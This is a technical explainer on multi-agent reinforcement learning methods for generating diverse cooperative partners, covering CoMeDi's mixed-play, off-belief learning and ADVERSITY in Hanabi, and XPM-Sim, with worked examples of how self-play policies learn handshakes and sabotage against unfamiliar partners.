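A handshake benefits the new policy because some states come up only in cross-play, where any help it gives lowers its objective. Sarkar and colleagues designed mixed-play to remove this advantage by adding training games that begin with a random mixture of the old and new policies' actions and then switch, without notice, to ordinary rewarded self-play. A cook that finds the plate still on the counter may be playing with an outsider, or it may be in a mixed-play game, where making soup earns a reward.

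The effect shows up in the earlier sum for a helpful action worth v, (s − αx) × v, where s and x count how often the new policy meets an observation in self-play and in cross-play. Suppose it also meets the observation m times in the rewarded part of an average mixed-play game, and that these games have weight β. Helping then adds

(s − αx + βm) × v.

If self-play never reaches the observation, s is zero, and helping raises the training objective only when βm is larger than αx. Mixed-play therefore has to visit the states where sabotage would happen, and its weight has to be high enough to overcome the cross-play penalty there.

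### The CoMeDi procedure

The full method is called CoMeDi, for "Cross-play optimized, Mixed-play enforced Diversity". It trains the first partner by plain self-play and then adds partners one at a time, leaving the earlier ones fixed. For each new partner, the training program repeats these steps until the policy stops changing:

1. Play a number of games between the new policy and every earlier one, and pick the earlier policy with the highest average score.
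2. Collect self-play games between two copies of the new policy.
3. Collect cross-play games between the new policy and the one picked in step 1.
4. Collect mixed-play games using the same two policies.
5. Estimate the average score in each kind of game and update the new policy.

A mixed-play game of T steps goes as follows:

1. Draw a switch time t at random, with every value from 1 to T equally likely.
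2. Until the switch, choose the old or the new policy at random for each player at each step, and take that player's action from the chosen policy. Discard the data.
3. Treat the state at the switch as the start of a new game. Let the new policy control both players until the end, and store their actions and rewards.

Sarkar and colleagues' slides illustrate this with an eight-step game. The first four steps are labelled self-play, cross-play, cross-play and self-play, and earn no reward. The last four are all self-play and count towards the reward.

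Let N be the new policy, B the most compatible earlier one, and M(N, B) the average reward in the second phase of mixed-play. Training minimises the loss

−J(N, N) + α × J(N, B) − β × M(N, B).

The first two terms are plain cross-play minimisation, written as a loss. The third rewards the new policy for carrying on well from a mixed state. (The published pseudocode has a sign slip in its update line, which as printed would increase this loss.)

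A new policy that moves away from one earlier policy's convention may drift towards another's, so the program checks at every round which earlier policy is most compatible with it. Because the earlier policies no longer change, the penalty depends only on what the new policy does, and Sarkar and colleagues found this more stable than training the whole set together. Researchers can also stop after any number of partners, since later ones don't affect those already trained.

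The method extends to larger teams. In cross-play, the program assigns each player one of the two conventions for the whole game. In the first phase of mixed-play, it chooses a convention again for each player at every step.

### Press-and-work with mixed-play

The press-and-work game has one press and one choice between Work and Idle, so the only useful switch time is right after the press. The old policy always presses L and the new one always presses R. Choosing between them at random for each player makes the four possible pairs of buttons equally likely. The new policy then controls both players for the second step.

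The handshaking policy idles when it finds that its own button is R and its partner's is L. If the buttons match, both players work and the team earns 1. If they differ, one of the players idles and the team earns nothing. The handshaking policy therefore averages 1/2 in mixed-play, while an honest policy, which always works, averages 1. The scores on the full objective are

handshaking: 1 − α × 0 + β × 1/2 = 1 + β/2

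honest: 1 − α + β.

Honest play scores highest only when β is greater than 2α. The new policy then does best by working every time, so training produces a copy of the old convention, perhaps with a different button. This is the right result for a game with only one solution. The set gains a redundant partner, but researchers can easily spot and remove it because it scores as well in cross-play as in self-play.

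Sarkar and colleagues suggest 0.5 for α and 1 for β as general default weights. In this game, those weights are exactly the break-even point, at which both policies score 1.5.

β has to be even higher in longer games. Suppose the players choose between Work and Idle n times after pressing, and the switch is equally likely to come after any step but the last. On average, (n + 1)/2 of the n rewards remain after the switch, and the handshaking policy loses half of them, but in cross-play it avoids the penalty on all n. The honest policy therefore scores higher only when β is greater than 4αn/(n + 1), which rises from 2α in the shortest game towards 4α in a very long one. Because this threshold stays below 4α, a high enough β can deter a handshake that happens once, at the start, however long the game is.

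### The Balance Beam experiment

Sarkar and colleagues tested different values of β in Balance Beam, the two-turn game in which players move one or two places along a short line and try to land together. The players start at random places and see the result of the first turn before making their second move. If they land apart, the team loses 0.2 points for each place of distance between them. If a player steps off the line, the team loses one point for each turn left, including the current one. Scores range from −2 to 2.

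Players need a convention because they can't stay where they are. If they stand on the second and third places, they can meet on the first or the fourth, but not where either already stands. The two handwritten test agents break such ties in opposite directions. Of the 25 pairs of starting places, 12 leave only one meeting place, so two competent conventions will often agree on the first turn. Players who have met always have at least two places to go next, so a new convention can always differ from the old one at some point in the game.

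The first policy played much like the right-biased agent, so a good second policy would score 2 in self-play, do well with the left-biased agent, and never step off the line. Sarkar and colleagues trained the second policy with α = 0.3 and four values of β.

| β | Self-play | Cross-play with first policy | Cross-play games ending off the line | Cross-play games with a perfect score | With left-biased agent | With right-biased agent |
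|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% | 1.128 | −0.656 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% | 1.272 | 0.096 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% | 1.384 | 0.128 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% | 1.232 | 0.160 |

Even the smallest weight stopped the players from stepping off the line. At a weight of 0.25, the policy still lost points in self-play, which Sarkar and colleagues attribute to poor moves made to lower the cross-play score. At 0.5, it played perfectly with its own copy and did better with the left-biased agent than any other version did. At 1, it matched the first policy's perfect score in 24% of cross-play games, and Sarkar and colleagues conclude that this weight overcorrects.

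The share of games that end off the line is the clearest sign of sabotage here. A negative average score is weaker evidence, because players who miss each other also lose points. Even the score of −0.656 with the right-biased agent could have come from misses alone.

The experiment also roughly measures how much mixed-play adds to a set of partners. Suppose half of all strangers play like the left-biased agent and half like the right-biased one. Coverage, the average score strangers get with their best match in the set, is 0.876 with the first policy alone. Adding the second policy raises it to 1.248 without mixed-play (β = 0), 1.320 at β = 0.25, 1.376 at 0.5 and 1.300 at 1. Most of the gain comes from the cross-play penalty, since the policy trained without mixed-play has learned to go left and is a useful addition even though it sabotages. Mixed-play adds at most another 0.128.

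For comparison, Sarkar and colleagues trained a pair of policies with the diversity term from ADAP, which rewards differences in action probabilities. The second policy scored 1.808 in self-play, 1.048 with the left-biased agent and 0.176 with the right-biased one. By the same calculation, the pair's coverage is 1.080. ADAP therefore found a leftward convention, though a weaker one. Its training was so unstable at the usual weights that Sarkar and colleagues had to reduce the weight of the diversity term.

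None of these figures comes with a reported spread across training runs, so the smaller differences between rows may be noise. Falls disappear at all three positive weights, so that result is easier to trust.

Balance Beam lasts only two turns, but there are signs of a similar benefit in Overcooked. In Coordination Ring, partners trained without mixed-play had average scores from 2.75 to 4.56. With β at 1, the range was 4.92 to 5.99, so the worst partner trained with mixed-play scored higher than the best one trained without it. In Cramped Room, the range was 4.12 to 5.96 without mixed-play and 5.0 to 5.88 with it, which suggests that mixed-play mainly helped the weaker partners there. Partners may have improved partly because they spent less effort on handshakes. But mixed-play also starts the team from many unusual states, and this extra practice could make partners more competent even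 if they had never learned to sabotage.

### Choosing α and β

Sarkar and colleagues start with the learning rate and network design that work best for ordinary self-play in the same game. They then set β to zero and look for the lowest α above which further increases do little to raise the self-play score or lower the cross-play score.

With α fixed, they choose β so that the average score in the rewarded part of mixed-play is slightly less than half the self-play score. The rewarded part lasts about half a game on average, so a score near half suggests that the team can continue smoothly from whatever state the mixture leaves it in. They also advise watching for signs of handshakes if the game has any. Games like Blind Bandits, where handshakes are impossible, don't need mixed-play.

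The rule for α relies on training without mixed-play, which is when sabotage is most likely. If the cross-play score keeps falling as α rises, the policies may be finding new conventions or getting better at sabotage, and the scores don't show which.

The rule for β catches some sabotage. In the press-and-work game with many rewards, an honest policy earns about half its self-play score in mixed-play, while the handshaking policy earns about a quarter. But the rule can't show that β is too high, because a copy of the old convention also continues to play well from mixed states. Researchers therefore also have to check that the cross-play score has stayed low. In Balance Beam, Sarkar and colleagues could choose between the four weights because they had three things a new task may lack: a perfect self-play score to aim for, an obviously harmful action to count, and two test agents standing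 in for strangers.

The weights other researchers have used vary a lot. When Loo and colleagues ran CoMeDi for comparison in Overcooked, they set β to 1 and α to 0.25 or 0.1, depending on the layout, so β was four or ten times α. In the rendezvous task, where they found that some later partners still sabotaged, β was only half of α. The press-and-work threshold doesn't apply directly to other games, but a poor result for CoMeDi may be partly due to the weights chosen.

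### When β is too high

A high β can discourage real differences between conventions as well as sabotage. Mixed-play starts the team in states that the old policy helped to create, and a team using a new convention may need time to recover from them. A team using a copy of the old convention doesn't, because that convention is well suited to those states.

Suppose an existing Overcooked convention delivers five dishes in self-play. A copy of it would also deliver five in cross-play, and 2.5 in the rewarded part of mixed-play. A new way of dividing the work delivers five in self-play and only one in cross-play, but 1.5 in mixed-play, because the cooks first have to clear up an arrangement they would never have made. With α at 0.5, the objectives are

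copy: 5 − 2.5 + 2.5β

new convention: 5 − 0.5 + 1.5β.

The new convention wins if β is below 2, and the copy wins if β is above 2. In general, if two policies do equally well in self-play, the one with the lower cross-play score wins only if α times the gap in cross-play scores exceeds β times what it loses in mixed-play.

The same comparison applies to sabotage, so a suitable β exists only if, for each point taken off the cross-play score, sabotage lowers the mixed-play score more than a real difference does. This was evidently the case in Balance Beam, where a β of 0.5 worked well. It may not be the case in a task where switching conventions halfway through lowers the score a lot, for example because the players have already committed to a plan and can't undo it. In such a task, a β high enough to prevent handshakes may also prevent the new convention, and training will then return a partner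 close to one already in the set.

### The extra games

CoMeDi has to simulate three kinds of game for each new partner, plus the games that determine which earlier partner is most compatible. Mixed-play uses data inefficiently because, on average, about half of each game serves only to reach a starting state. Loo and colleagues point out that each game supplies only one starting state and that the states before it go unused, and they propose a method that uses them.

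The number of networks grows too. CoMeDi's implementation uses one network per partner to choose actions and a separate network, called a critic, to estimate the expected score of each pairing. A set of eight partners needs eight action networks and 64 critics. This was manageable in Overcooked, where training took about three hours per configuration on a single graphics card. Despite the extra networks, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) used CoMeDi in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* as one of four learning methods to generate partners for a large benchmark based on a newer version of Overcooked.

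### States that the mixture rarely visits

In the press-and-work game, a single random step can produce the button presses seen in cross-play. A longer signal makes this much less likely. Suppose the players press buttons k times before choosing once between Work and Idle, and can see all the presses when they choose. The new policy always presses R, and idles only if its own presses were all R and its partner's were all L, which happens in every game with the old policy.

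In mixed-play, it can happen only if the switch comes after the last press and every random choice before that has the required outcome. The chance is one in 16 with two presses and one in 96 with three. Sabotage loses a point only in these games, so β must exceed 16α to deter it after two presses and 96α after three. No one would train with such weights, because so high a β would also discourage real differences.

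This calculation covers only what the objective rewards. A neural network that has learned to cooperate after many similar sequences may well cooperate after this one, even though sabotage would score higher. The problem is also smaller when a policy sees only the current state, because many sequences can leave the kitchen in the same state. For example, a plate left on the counter looks the same whichever policy failed to pick it up.

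Wang and colleagues raise a related objection. They doubt that a random mixture is the right source of starting states, since an ego agent training with the finished partner will meet the states that the two reach together. They compared two versions of their method, ROTATE. One rewarded cooperation from states that came up in real cross-play, and the other used mixed-play. The first version produced better ego agents in five of six tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting states were the reason, but the mixed-play version also measured the ego agent's failures differently, so the comparison can't confirm this.

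### Signals that players can repeat

Sarkar and colleagues give no guarantee about the partners that CoMeDi produces, and they describe a case in which mixed-play fails. Mixed-play relies on players losing a lot of reward when they repeat a handshake. If players can signal at any time without losing reward, two copies of a policy can recognise each other again just after the switch and lose very little. Such signals, which have no direct effect on the task, are known as cheap talk.

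Suppose the players in the press-and-work game can press a button on every turn while they work. After an opening press, they have n turns, each with a possible reward of 1. The new policy always presses R and works only if its partner's last press was R. It earns all n rewards with a copy of itself and none with the old policy, which always presses L.

When a mixed-play game switches to self-play, there is a three-in-four chance that at least one player's last press was L, in which case the team loses the next reward. By the turn after that, both players have pressed R and are cooperating again. The policy therefore loses an average of 0.75 points in mixed-play, however long the game is, while the penalty it avoids in cross-play grows with every turn. Honest play scores higher only when β is greater than 4αn/3, which is 40α for a game of 30 turns.

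The tuning rule would not reveal the problem. With 30 turns, this policy scores 30 in self-play and 14.75 in the rewarded part of mixed-play, which is slightly less than half, as the rule recommends.

Sarkar and colleagues suggest removing unnecessary signals from the game or penalising some of them. This is practical when players signal through a separate channel that researchers can switch off, but harder when they signal through ordinary actions, such as a cook's small detour on the way to the stove. A detour wastes some time, but in a long game the loss may be too small for mixed-play to have much effect.

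### Policies with memory

Long signals are the biggest problem for policies with memory, and switching policies mid-game causes them further difficulties. Their networks carry an internal record from one step to the next, and each network learns its own way of encoding it. When Wang and colleagues extended ROTATE to a game with hidden information, they found that a policy taking over mid-game could not interpret the previous policy's record. They solved this by giving all the policies a shared estimate of the hidden state.

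Sarkar and colleagues trained policies for Overcooked that had no memory and could see the whole kitchen. They expect CoMeDi to do less well in Hanabi, where cards are hidden, than the method Cui and colleagues designed for that game.

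## How do off-belief constraints prevent sabotage in Hanabi?

In mixed-play, a policy can't be sure which kind of game it is in, because its partner may change partway through. ADVERSITY (short for "adversarial diversity"), which Cui and colleagues designed for Hanabi at about the same time, also keeps the policy uncertain about its partner. At every turn, it draws a new partner inside an imagined copy of the game and redraws the cards that the player can't see. It builds on off-belief learning, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) to stop agents from inventing private codes.

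### How accidents become codes

A Hanabi player can learn more from a hint than its literal content. If the partner points out a green card, the player knows for certain that the card is green. Hu and colleagues call this grounded information. If the two players have a convention of naming a card's colour only when it is playable, the player can also infer that the green card is playable, but this inference is reliable only if the partner follows the convention.

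Self-play can produce such agreements by accident. A network starts training with random weights, so a policy may happen to take some action X slightly more often when its partner holds a playable card. The partner learns this correlation and starts playing a card whenever it sees X. The team scores, which strengthens both habits until X reliably means "play your card", even if X itself reveals nothing about that card. Another training run starts with different chance correlations and ends up with a different code.

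Codes can also build on one another. Once a certain hint means "play this card", a player can signal something more urgent by not playing the card. Two copies of the same policy can follow these codes, but an outsider cannot work them out.

### A fixed assumption about the past

Off-belief learning breaks this loop by fixing how players interpret past actions. It uses a belief model, which estimates the hidden cards from what a player has observed, assuming that a given policy chose the past actions. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of hidden cards is proportional to

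P(cards) × P(observations given the cards) × P(actions given the cards).

In self-play, the last factor comes from the policy in training, so it changes as the players develop codes. Off-belief learning instead takes it from a fixed policy, which Hu and colleagues call π₀. If π₀ acts at random regardless of the players' cards, the last factor is the same for every possible hand and cancels out. *The Convention Gap* (2026) describes this starting point as one where past actions carry almost no information beyond their literal content.

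The policy in training, π₁, takes the action with the highest expected return on the assumption that π₀ took all the past actions and π₁ will take all the future ones. The value of an action a is therefore

the average, over hidden cards drawn from π₀'s belief model, of (the reward for a + the expected return of π₁ from then on).

Training a best response to a random partner would be a simpler way to rule out codes, but the resulting policy would be optimised for a partner that keeps acting at random, so it would gain nothing by sharing information. Hu and colleagues show how this differs from off-belief learning with a small game in which Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob can guess which it is. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn on a light without losing any points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the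 pet. She can also end the game and earn 1 point, and Bob can earn half a point by declining to guess.

Agents trained by self-play used the light as a code. When Hu and colleagues paired agents from ten separate runs, about half the pairs earned 10 points and the rest lost 10, because the light meant "cat" in some runs and "dog" in others. Under off-belief learning, Bob learns nothing from the light, so a guess is worth zero on average and he would take the half point instead. Removing the barrier loses 5 points but lets Bob see the pet and earn 10. The net gain of 5 is more than any other option offers, and the agents from all ten runs removed the barrier. The best response to a random partner was to end the game for 1 point, since a random Bob would guess no better after seeing the pet.

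### Fictitious transitions

Hanabi has far too many possible histories for an exact calculation, so Hu and colleagues estimate the values from simulated games. At each turn of a training game, the program does the following:

1. The active player picks an action with the current policy.
2. The belief model draws a new hand for this player, consistent with what it has observed, and the program sets up an imagined game with these cards.
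3. The program applies the action in the imagined game, where the partner replies with the current policy.
4. The program adds the rewards from these two moves to the estimated value of the player's next turn, and trains the policy towards the total.
5. The program applies the same action in the real game, ignores the real reward and moves on to the next turn.

Steps 2 to 4 are called a fictitious transition. Suppose the partner has just taken action X, and the active player holds a playable card. Playing it would score in the real game, but the belief model draws the imagined hand without regard to X, so the imagined card is playable only as often as the hints and visible cards imply. If those odds are poor, playing after X loses on average, so X never comes to signal a playable card.

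In ordinary self-play, a player's best action depends on how it interprets past moves, and that interpretation depends on the policy being learned, so there may be many solutions. Once the interpretation is fixed, the best action depends only on what happens later, so the policy can be worked out backwards from the end of the game. Hu and colleagues prove that π₀ fully determines π₁, provided that π₁ chooses actions by a slightly randomised rule that leaves no ties to break. In theory, every training run should therefore find the same policy.

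A policy without conventions misses useful inferences, so Hu and colleagues repeat the procedure in levels. Level 1 starts from the random policy, level 2 uses a belief model trained on level 1's games, and so on. A level 1 player sometimes names a card's colour first and sometimes its rank, depending on which is more likely to leave the partner with a card it can play. A level 2 player can use this order as evidence about the card. Higher levels therefore do have conventions, but these are based on sensible play at the level below.

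In two-player Hanabi, level 1 agents averaged 20.92 points with copies of themselves and 20.85 with agents from other runs. By level 4, these scores rose to 24.10 and 23.76. The level 4 agents averaged 16.76 with Clone Bot, which imitates human players, up from 13.56 at level 1. A set of self-play agents from earlier research averaged 0.83 with Clone Bot.

Off-belief learning does not produce varied partners, however, because it is designed to reach the same policy every time. It may therefore miss other good conventions. Sarkar and colleagues point out that in Blind Bandits it would always settle on the easy convention S, and that higher levels would stay there. Training a varied set of partners requires some pressure away from the conventions already found.

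### One training step of ADVERSITY

ADVERSITY adds this pressure to the fictitious transitions. It starts with a repulser and trains a new policy to differ from it. The real training games are always self-play. At each turn, the program does the following:

1. The active player picks an action, using only what it has observed.
2. The program draws a random number to choose between a repulsive transition, with probability λ, and an ordinary one, with probability 1 − λ.
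3. In an ordinary transition, the belief model of the level below draws the hidden hand, a copy of the new policy makes the next move, and the rewards keep their sign. In a repulsive transition, the repulser's belief model draws the hand as if the repulser had taken every past action, the repulser makes the next move, and the program inverts the rewards for both moves.
4. The program adds the estimated value of the player's next turn and trains the new policy towards the total.
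5. The real game continues with the action from step 1.

Let r be the reward for the player's action, r′ the reward for the partner's reply, and V the value of the player's next turn. Leaving out the small discount on later rewards, the value of an action a is

(1 − λ) × E_own[r + r′ + V] + λ × E_rep[−r − r′ + V].

E_own is the average over ordinary transitions, and E_rep is the average over repulsive ones. V keeps its sign in both because the inversion lasts for only one exchange. V, which Cui and colleagues call a difference value function, estimates the future return assuming that at each later turn the repulser steps in for a single exchange with probability λ.

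The new policy cannot act differently with the repulser, because it picks its action before the program draws the partner, and nothing in the history affects the draw. After an odd discard or a missing handshake, the chance of a repulsive transition is still exactly λ. Plain cross-play minimisation rewarded sabotage because some observations were much more common in cross-play than in self-play. ADVERSITY keeps the ratio the same at every turn. A helpful action worth v under both beliefs adds

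(1 − λ)v − λv = (1 − 2λ)v,

which is positive whenever λ is below one half. At λ = 0.25, helping is worth half its usual value, and sabotage costs half its usual price.

The penalty is still substantial. A λ of 0.25 corresponds to an α of one third, as in the worst-response baseline. With this setting, the new policy will give up one point of its own team's reward to reduce the reward of its pairing with the repulser by more than three points. It can do this only through actions that it also uses with its own copies.

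Redrawing the hidden cards with the repulser's belief model also makes the repulser less likely to face situations unlike any in its training. The repulser chooses its reply on the assumption that earlier hints followed its own convention. If the cards came from the new policy's games, the repulser would often face unfamiliar situations, and its mistakes would reveal little about whether the two conventions differ. The redrawn cards also test whether the player's action would suit a game in which all the earlier hints had followed the repulser's convention.

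### One hint under two beliefs

Rank Bot, one of the four repulsers, mostly uses rank hints to get its partner to play a card. Hu and colleagues give the example of a partner who has just drawn a red 3 when the red stack has reached 2. Rank Bot hints "3", and a partner with the same convention plays the card, assuming it is red.

Suppose instead that the red, green and blue stacks have all reached 2, the other two stacks are empty, and a hint has told the player that one of its cards is a 3. The player can't see any other 3s. Six of the ten 3s in the deck could be played, so under the grounded belief, the card is playable with probability 0.6. Suppose also that Rank Bot gives this hint almost only for playable cards, so the probability under its belief model is 0.95.

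For simplicity, we count a successful play as 1, a lost life as −1 and any other move as 0, and ignore everything that happens later. Playing the card is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 under the grounded belief and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 under the repulser's. The table compares this card with three others, using the grounded belief for ordinary transitions and setting λ to 0.25.

| What the player knows about the card | Value of playing it, grounded belief | Value of playing it, Rank Bot's belief | Value in training |
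|---|---|---|---|
| A 3, from a rank hint | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.9 = −0.075 |
| Its colour only, from a colour hint | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35 |
| A red 3, from two hints | 1 | 1 | 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 |
| A 5 | −1 | −1 | −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5 |

In the example, the visible cards also make the second card playable with probability 0.6, but Rank Bot rarely uses colour hints for playable cards, so its belief model puts the probability at 0.1.

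Without the repulsive transitions, the player would gamble on both of the first two cards, but with them it plays the card with the colour hint and leaves the one with the rank hint alone. If the player knows exactly what a card is, the two beliefs agree, so it still plays the good card and keeps the 5.

The repulsive transitions also affect which hints the new policy gives. Since the reward for the repulser's reply is inverted, training favours hints that the repulser misinterprets. The Hanabi tests for sabotage would not detect this. But the new policy's own copy must also interpret the hint correctly, and at λ = 0.25 the copy's result counts three times as much as the repulser's. The method is supposed to find differences of this kind, where a hint works well within one convention but misleads a partner using another.

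### Seven levels

Cui and colleagues train each new policy in seven levels. At level 1, ordinary transitions use the grounded belief, and at each later level they use the belief model from the level below. From level 1 to level 7, λ is 0.25, 0.17, 0.09, 0.01, 0, 0 and 0.

Repulsion is strongest while the policy relies mainly on grounded information and has not yet formed conventions. For example, level 1 might slightly prefer to give colour hints for playable cards. The belief model trained on its games learns this preference, so at level 2 a colour hint is stronger evidence that a card is playable. Later levels can build on this even after the penalty is removed. The last three levels are ordinary off-belief learning from an unusual starting point.

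The schedule makes the results harder to interpret. Cui and colleagues report scores only for the top level, which they trained with no penalty, while their baseline kept its penalty to the end. The absence of sabotage could be due partly to the random choice of partner and partly to these last three levels. Sabotage counts for levels 1 to 4 would help separate the two causes.

### Results for the four repulsers

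Cui and colleagues tested ADVERSITY with the same four repulsers as their baseline, again training three policies against each.

| Repulser | Self-play | Cross-play with repulser | Cards played per game that were known to be unplayable | Cross-play between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 24.22 | 1.94 | 0.06 | 24.09 |
| Color Bot | 24.03 | 2.98 | 0.10 | 10.93 |
| Clone Bot | 23.94 | 7.48 | 0.05 | 21.38 |
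| OBL | 24.11 | 9.07 | 0.09 | 8.33 |

The self-play scores are slightly higher than the baseline's, so avoiding sabotage did not make the policies less skilled. Harmful plays almost disappeared. The cross-play scores are also higher than the baseline's, as one would expect from players who have different conventions but are both trying to score well.

The results with Rank Bot as the repulser are the most convincing evidence against sabotage. All three policies learned to use colour hints for playable cards, and they play almost as well with each other as with copies of themselves. They average only about two points with Rank Bot, but between 19.76 and 20.41 with Color Bot and just over 20 with OBL. They never trained with Color Bot or OBL, and a policy that sabotaged unfamiliar partners would not score this well with them. However, a set that already contains Color Bot may gain little from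 these policies, because ADVERSITY compares a new policy with only one repulser.

The three policies trained against Color Bot scored at most 9.17 with Rank Bot, so they had not simply learned to use rank hints. They had not all found the same alternative either, since one pair scored 21.15 together while the other two pairs scored 8.67 and 2.97.

The scores behind the average for OBL vary even more. The three policies scored 1.67, 5.53 and 20.00 with their repulser, so one of them was still largely compatible with the agent it was supposed to differ from. This may be because the final levels, which have no penalty, drifted back towards the usual outcome of off-belief learning. The policies had still changed some habits. OBL tends to answer a discard with another discard, while the policies trained against it learned to discard their last card as a signal to play.

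The low agreement between seeds for Color Bot and OBL suggests that the method is less reproducible than the theory of off-belief learning implies. The theory assumes exact beliefs and complete training. Even in the game with Alice and Bob, Hu and colleagues found that separate runs diverged at higher levels, because some situations came up too rarely for the agents to learn them well and each level amplified errors from the level below.

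Cui and colleagues compared repeated runs of a single program, which limits what their high agreement scores can show. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) examined whether such scores predict agreement between separately written programs. They made 22 versions of Other-Play, a training method that stops agents from exploiting interchangeable features such as card colours, and kept the 11 that played well enough. In the game Yokai, policies from different versions averaged 4.85 points together, compared with 4.89 for policies from the same version. This is reassuring for Other-Play, but they leave open whether the same holds for off-belief learning.

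### What the game must allow

ADVERSITY requires games in which players take turns. If two players act at the same time, neither has a past action to interpret, so off-belief learning is no different from self-play. Hu and colleagues give the example of a one-step game in which two players earn a point if they both choose the same option out of two. Different training runs could settle on different options.

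They suggest converting such games by having the players move in turn and hiding the first move until both have chosen. This makes the result unique but can make it worse. In the one-step game, the second player would assume that the first had chosen at random, so both options would look equally good and it would choose at random too. The team would then earn the point only half the time. Changing the order of the players can also change the resulting policy.

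All players must also be able to see every action, as they can in Hanabi, and the program needs a simulator that it can restart from any imagined hand. Restarting is easy in a card game but would be hard in a task with physical robots or real people, where researchers can't replace the hidden part of the situation and replay the last move.

Relying on grounded information limits which conventions the method can find. Each level builds on inferences available at the level below, so an arbitrary code, such as one in which a hint about red means "play your second card", is unlikely to form. This helps if strangers are unlikely to use such codes. But people do learn and follow arbitrary rules from one another, and a set of partners generated this way may not include any who follow such rules.

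### Belief models and computing time

Each new policy takes seven rounds of policy training, so the twelve in the results took 84. Each policy also needs a belief model for every level and another for the repulser. Each round of policy training ran 6,400 games in parallel and made three million network updates. Cui and colleagues did not have enough computers to train all seven levels at once, so they trained the first four together and then the last three. They name the amount of computing required as the method's main limitation, because it makes a large set of partners hard to produce. In principle, researchers could build such a set by repeatedly training new policies to differ from earlier ones.

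Off-belief learning takes a lot of compute even without repulsion. Forkel and colleagues report that a two-player run up to level 6 took more than 240 hours on one graphics card, compared with more than 40 for a standard method. With a higher entropy bonus, the standard method also achieved better agreement between seeds than off-belief learning. A higher entropy bonus may therefore avoid arbitrary codes with less compute, although it does not push a policy away from a repulser.

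The belief models can also be wrong. Level 1 relies on a model trained on random games, which usually score close to zero, but training soon produces games that score about 20 points. *Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect in a harder version of Hanabi with two lives, where an impossible imagined hand corrupted the player's information. The belief model produced a possible hand on only 83% of turns, and level 1 agents from different runs averaged 16.71 points together. When the model was also trained on histories from the policy that would use it, it produced possible hands on more than 99.5% of turns, and the average rose to 21.15. The paper describes this fix as a rough approximation that may fail if the two policies differ too much.

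ADVERSITY may be especially prone to this problem. The repulser's belief model has to infer hands from the new policy's histories, which look less like the repulser's own games as the new policy learns to differ. Cui and colleagues drew ten hands at each turn, used the first possible one, and had to discard fewer than 1% of the transitions. This sampling rules out many impossible hands, but a possible hand can still be very unlikely under the repulser's convention. Both sides of the comparison may therefore be least accurate where the policies differ most.

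### Games with nothing hidden

Sarkar and colleagues object that redrawing the history can't help in games like Overcooked. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so there is no hidden information for a belief model to redraw. Some states of the kitchen also arise only in cross-play. For example, if a cook from the same convention would always have picked up the plate, no history consistent with self-play can leave it on the counter.

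In the press-and-work game, the new policy always presses R, so a game where its partner has pressed L cannot be self-play. The buttons are visible, so a belief model can't change the L to an R. The objection is correct about the redrawing, but the random choice of partner does not depend on hidden information. If a training game did reach this point, the program would still choose an ordinary transition with probability 1 − λ, so working would be worth 1 − 2λ more than idling.

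However, ADVERSITY's real training games are all self-play, so they would hardly ever reach this point. The new policy would have no incentive to idle there, but it would also get little practice at working there, so it might fail through brittleness instead of sabotage. Mixed-play has an advantage in such games because it starts the team in states that the old policy helped create.

The short repulsive transitions would probably cause another problem in Overcooked. In Hanabi, a single exchange often reveals that two conventions clash, because a player can misread a hint and play the wrong card on the next move. But two cooks with different plans may take many steps to get in each other's way. The imagined exchange with the repulser would end long before they failed to deliver a soup, so the inverted rewards would all be zero.

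## Does training from reachable cross-play states replace mixed-play?

ADVERSITY's imagined exchanges are too short for a game like Overcooked, while mixed-play runs for long enough but uses only one starting state per game. Loo and colleagues try to avoid both problems with XPM-Sim, a version of cross-play minimisation. It stores the states reached in cross-play games and uses a simulator to start rewarded self-play from any of them. This trains the new policy to cooperate in the states where the cross-play penalty would otherwise teach it to sabotage.

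### Starting from stored states

A state is reachable for a pair of policies if they can get to it from the start of the game within the time limit. For a new policy N and an earlier policy B, the reachable self-play states are those that two copies of N can reach, and the reachable cross-play states are those that N and B can reach together.

In the press-and-work game, two copies of the handshaking policy always reach the state with two Rs, while cross-play always reaches a state with one R and one L. Plain cross-play minimisation starts every game from the beginning, so N reaches a mixed state only in cross-play, where the reward counts against it.

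XPM-Sim can start a game there directly. It needs a dynamics model, a program that takes a state and both players' actions and works out the next state and the reward. Training then maximises

S(N) − α × X(N, B).

S(N) is N's average score in simulated self-play games. Some of these games start from reachable self-play states and others from reachable cross-play states. X(N, B) is the average score of N and B in simulated cross-play games, which all start from reachable cross-play states. B is the earlier policy that currently scores highest with N, but the cross-play states used for S(N) can come from games with any earlier policy.

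These are the two terms of plain cross-play minimisation, with no mixed-play term and no β. The extra starting states in the first term have to replace mixed-play. A 400-step cross-play game can supply hundreds of these states, and the program can store the game and reuse it.

Wang and colleagues describe two ways to train from cross-play states, only one of which needs an environment that can restart from any state. In that one, the program stores cross-play states and begins self-play from them. In the other, it plays cross-play up to a random step, switches to self-play, and trains only on what follows. The second method is close to CoMeDi's procedure, except that CoMeDi chooses between the old and new policies at every step before the switch, so it can start self-play from states that neither pair would ever reach.

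### The claim of equivalence

Loo and colleagues state in Proposition 4.2 that self-play from cross-play states is equivalent to mixed-play for preventing handshakes and sabotage. The current version of their paper supports this claim with an experiment but no proof, although an earlier version referred readers to a proof in an appendix.

The two methods start from different states, so they can't be equivalent in every game. In the earlier game with k presses before one choice between Work and Idle, the sequence that triggers sabotage is all R from the new policy and all L from its partner. Mixed-play rarely produces this sequence when k is large, but real cross-play produces it every time, so XPM-Sim always stores the resulting state.

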